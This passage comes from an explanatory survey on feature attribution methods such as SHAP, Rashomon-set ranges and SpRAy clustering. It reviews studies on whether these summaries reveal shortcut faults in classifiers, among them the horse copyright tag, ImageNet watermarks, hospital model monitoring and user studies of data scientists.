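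2. For each remaining pair, check whether the same feature has the larger attribution in every model. If so, record that order. If not, leave the pair unordered.

The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. For the five networks, X₁ and X₂ both ranked above X₃, but neither ranked above the other.

There are usually too many accurate models to check one by one, so the researchers calculate the highest and lowest possible attributions directly. For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least m of them. A forest's SHAP value is the average of its trees' SHAP values, so the lowest possible value is the average of the m lowest values from single trees. They can also calculate the range directly for regression models that add up one curve per feature. It extends equally far above and below the best model's attribution,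 by an amount proportional to the square root of the extra error allowed.

On the Adult data, the method included all forests with at least 798 of the 1,000 trees. Their error was at most 17%, about three percentage points above the best. They agreed on 54% of the statements about the signs and order of the attributions that a single model would have provided. For one person with a high predicted chance of a good income, every forest ranked education first and being married second, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied.

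Another test used models trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The score was 6 for a 22-year-old Black man with no previous offences and 3 for a 54-year-old white man with three previous offences. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the difference. But in some models whose loss was at most 2% higher, the contribution of race had the opposite sign. Age had the largest role in all of them.

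This result shows only that a single fitted model was not enough to determine whether race affected the scores. It does not rule out an effect, and the imitations used 7 features, while COMPAS uses 137.

Laberge and colleagues require every model to agree, so one exception among 1,000 models is enough to reject a conclusion. They defend this strict rule on the grounds that majority votes can produce circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A, and that a model within the error limit is still a good model. However, the choice of limit is partly arbitrary, and a high limit can leave almost nothing to report. The method also does not yet work for neural networks, whose Rashomon sets are too large to estimate realistically.

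The same idea applies to global rankings. Suppose we add E, the exact copy of A, to the four-feature example. A model could use 2A, 2E or A + E and make the same predictions for every real case. With interventional SHAP, A's mean absolute attribution is 1.00, 0 or 0.50 respectively, and E's is 0, 1.00 or 0.50. B ranks above C and D in all three models, but the ranks of A and E vary. More training data can rule out models that fit by luck, but it can't distinguish these three unless it includes a case in which A and E differ.

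### Confidence intervals for the true relationship

An interval for one trained model's score can be very narrow and still far from the score that the true relationship between the features and the outcome would give. Z, the irrelevant feature with a spurious effect on the model, scores 1.50 in every sample, so its standard error is zero, but its score under the true relationship would be 0.

Whitehouse and colleagues developed confidence intervals for this second quantity. They show that averaging a fitted model's SHAP values is not enough, because the model's errors bias the score. This bias would be negligible only if those errors shrank faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grew, which is unrealistic for a flexible model.

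Their method adds one correction for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another, based on the true outcomes, for errors in the model. The mean absolute value needs an extra step because the absolute value function has a corner at zero, where the usual mathematics fails. They replace the corner with a smooth curve that becomes sharper as the sample grows.

Intervals for observational SAGE values have a further source of error, because the analyst has to model how the features depend on one another. If the chosen type of model can't represent the real dependence, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value. Gnasso proves an upper limit on this error that is proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real dependence and the closest one that type of model can represent. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

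Whitehouse and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using interventional SHAP, but it generally requires every combination of feature values to be possible, which rules out features like H and K.

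## Have such summaries exposed faults that people had missed?

Summaries have exposed a few faults that nobody had noticed, but some of the best-known examples are rediscoveries. The interpretation tree showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", but a single LIME explanation had already revealed this. The most famous case, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, is also partly a rediscovery.

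### A tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older type of model that works from statistics of small image patches. The test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The models were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

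The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from the same website. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to the questioner's body language.

The researchers then edited pictures to check that the model used the tag. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

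They had first noticed the tag by reading heatmaps one at a time, which would take too long for a large dataset. They therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps so that a person needs to inspect only the clusters.

### How SpRAy works

1. Make a heatmap for every image of one class. The method passes the class score backwards through the model, using the same rule as concept relevance propagation.
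2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps.
4. Calculate the matrix L = D − W. W contains a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and the diagonal of D contains each heatmap's number of links.
5. Find the eigenvalues of L and sort them from lowest to highest. A large jump between two neighbouring eigenvalues suggests how many clusters there are.
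6. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and look at the images in each one.

The fifth step works because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are close to zero instead. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

We can apply the same steps to the attribution matrix of the four-feature example. With 800 rows, k is about 7, and every row has at least nine others with identical attributions. If the links connect all the rows within each group, the rows would form eight separate groups and give eight zero eigenvalues. None of these groups indicates a fault. SpRAy finds cases that the model handles differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is a problem.

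SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. The model used the horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of portrait photographs and one of landscape photographs. Clustering the images themselves did not separate these groups, and neither did clustering the neural network's heatmaps.

The eigenvalues also showed which classes to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all 20 classes by how clearly the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps separated into clusters, and horses came first, followed by boats. The model turned out to recognise boats mainly by the water around them.

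### A fault that people had missed in the heatmaps

SpRAy exposed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty strips beside each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a plane in the sky, this produced plain blue strips. One cluster of heatmaps showed that the network was using these strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

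The researchers tested the finding by filling the strips in other ways. For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise lowered it the most. For photographs of other things, plain sky-blue strips raised the score. The strips affected the score more at the top and bottom of an image than at the sides, which matched the heatmaps.

### Searching ImageNet

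In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) adapted SpRAy for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Comparing the eigenvalues of so many classes by hand is impractical, so they scored each class by how far apart its clusters are relative to the spread within them, then inspected the classes with the highest scores.

The clusters included garbage trucks with the same watermark, mannequins wearing stoles, and mountain bikes in photographs with a distinctive grey border. A high score did not always mean a fault. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters showed good examples, and the suspicious cluster, which contained men's bare upper bodies, ranked third.

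To see what the score might miss, Anders and colleagues inspected 20 classes with the lowest scores and 63 chosen at random. They found occasional faults even in the lowest-scoring classes, and concluded that a low score does not guarantee that a class has no faults.

They also planted a fault in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, they coloured 20% of its images and trained a network. The clustering clearly separated coloured from white images for six of the ten digits. The researchers then coloured all the validation images to find out which networks relied on colour. For five of those six digits, accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 30%. But the network for the digit 8 also misclassified many coloured digits as 8s, and SpRAy did not reveal this.

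Shortcuts are hard to find partly because images that contain them usually contain genuine evidence too. Anders and colleagues added a small patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in another dataset, CIFAR-10, then looked for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity. This method picked out the patched images no better than chance. It worked perfectly when the researchers put the patch on images of other things and labelled those images as aeroplanes.

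*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a pattern holds across a dataset, which SpRAy lacks. The test divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions and compares the rankings from three models.

### Monitoring a hospital model

For tabular data, the most detailed evidence comes from Lundberg and colleagues, who studied a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures over the four years from June 2012, with 2,185 features for each. They trained the model on the first year and simulated its use over the next three.

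Hospitals usually monitor a model by its average error. In three examples, Lundberg and colleagues instead tracked the SHAP values of the loss, which show how much each feature reduces or increases the error.

The researchers introduced the first fault deliberately. For the last third of the data, they swapped two operating rooms, so that procedures in room 6 were recorded under room 13 and vice versa. The swap was not visible in the average error, but the plot for room 6 changed abruptly where the swap began. A fault that affects few cases is easy to miss in an average. If a swap affected 1% of procedures and increased their squared error by half, the overall error would rise by only about 0.5%.

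The second was a fault nobody had known about. The general anaesthesia feature suddenly began to increase the model's error and did so for a while. The researchers traced this to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records that had affected some procedures.

The third was a gradual change. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, improved the model's accuracy at first but eventually reduced it. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long a common treatment for the condition took, so the relationship the model had learned was out of date even though the records were correct.

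These examples show what the method can find, but not how often it would find a fault. A hospital would also need a way to choose which of the 2,185 plots to look at. If it tested every feature for a trend at the usual 5% level, it would expect about 109 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The atrial fibrillation trend, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, would have passed a much stricter test. Procedure times are also unusually easy to monitor, because the true outcome is known within hours.

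### Planting a shortcut

Case studies rarely mention the faults that a method missed, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced faults in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag or a striped pattern to the images of one class, or blurred the backgrounds.

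To confirm that each faulty model relied on its shortcut, they added the tag, stripes or blur to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if its shortcut changed its answer to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every shortcut did so less than 10% of the time.

The researchers then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods, using a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and above 0.75 high similarity. The table gives the range of scores for the tag.

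| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, image with tag: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model, image with tag: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Image without tag: similarity between the two models' heatmaps | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag, but the second shows that they also highlight a tag the model does not use. For dogs, the simplest method, which uses the model's gradient, even scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

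The last row represents a user who does not know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps would not alert this user. For three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar, but someone who has just one model cannot compare them, and nothing in the images points to a tag.

This test is harder than SpRAy's, because a fifth of the horse photographs in SpRAy's test contained the tag. Clustering can find a shortcut only if it appears in the images being explained. Analysts looking for shortcuts should therefore include the training data or other data from the same source.

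Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
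|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps were less positive about the faulty model than those who saw no explanation, but they did not reject it. The only group that rejected it received both a warning and a list of named concepts, which could include the shortcut itself. No participants saw clusters of heatmaps, so the study does not show how well they would have done with SpRAy.

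### Newer detection tests

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion that explanations fail to reveal unknown shortcuts. It argues that some types of explanation may be effective and proposes a way to compare them.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) gives the clearest detection rate. Its method searches for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings that mattered to a classifier. The researchers planted five misleading correlations in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four. For the other, it reported a continuous sound when the real shortcut was wind. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. The result is promising because the method was not given the faults in advance, but five correlations are too few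 for a reliable rate.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a less direct sign of a fault, a fall in the average attribution of genuine concepts. It plants a shortcut in image classifiers at increasing rates and measures this average over a fixed list of concepts, 26 for photographs of faces and 103 for everyday scenes. The average fell together with accuracy on images without the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. Such a fall suggests that the model now relies on something else, but doesn't show what. An analyst would also need an earlier or cleaner model for comparison.

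### Data scientists who explained the faults away

People can miss a fault even when a display shows it clearly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on an altered version of the Adult census data. Five used SHAP plots. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and can be plotted directly. The table shows how many people noticed each of four problems with the data.

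| Problem | People who noticed |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

This scoring was generous, since it counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. The participants did better on two broader questions. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it.

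The false ages caused an obvious spike at 38 in the plots, but some people found reasons to accept it. One said that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another was satisfied after finding that the average ages in the dataset agreed with SHAP, but this check could not have exposed the problem because it used the same faulty data. On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

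In a larger survey of 197 people, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half of the participants so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to consider it ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 2% could accurately explain what the scores in the global importance chart meant, and almost half did not understand them at all.

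Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. Users of the additive model also read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs. But every participant used one of the two tools, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed more or fewer problems without it.

### Why some faults come to light

The copyright tag, the blue strips and the operating room were easy to point to once someone looked in the right place. A blurred background is harder to point to because it isn't confined to one place, and the audio method gave a vague description because the label "wind" was unused. A tag that moves around is also harder to find. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining heatmaps across a dataset assumes that a shortcut contributes in the same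 place each time. The horse tag produced two clusters even though it was always near the bottom of the picture.

Common shortcuts are easier to find because models learn them more strongly and people see them more often. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a varying share of the training images in one class. The more common the patch was, the more of the highest attributions fell inside it. Someone who reads 20 random heatmaps has a 99% chance of seeing a shortcut at least once if it appears in a fifth of the images, but only an 18% chance if it appears in 1%. Clustering helps because it covers every image, but it can still miss very rare patterns. If SpRAy links each of 800 heatmaps to seven others, a pattern that occurs in only seven of them can't form a separate cluster.

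Even a clear pattern needs to be tested on the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps indicated that only the Fisher vector classifier used hurdles to recognise horses, while the neural network used the jumping horse and its rider. Both classifiers were better at recognising horses in photographs with hurdles, so accuracy alone can't confirm this difference. Editing the hurdles out of the photographs would directly test whether each classifier used them.

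For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) begins with an easier check. It takes training examples that contain a suspicious cue but lack the label that usually goes with it, and measures how often the model predicts that label anyway. If this happens significantly more often than in examples without the cue, the method then edits the text to see whether the prediction changes. The first step requires existing examples that have the cue without its usual label. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to create their own by adding the copyright tag to an image of a car, because the tag appeared mainly on images of horses.
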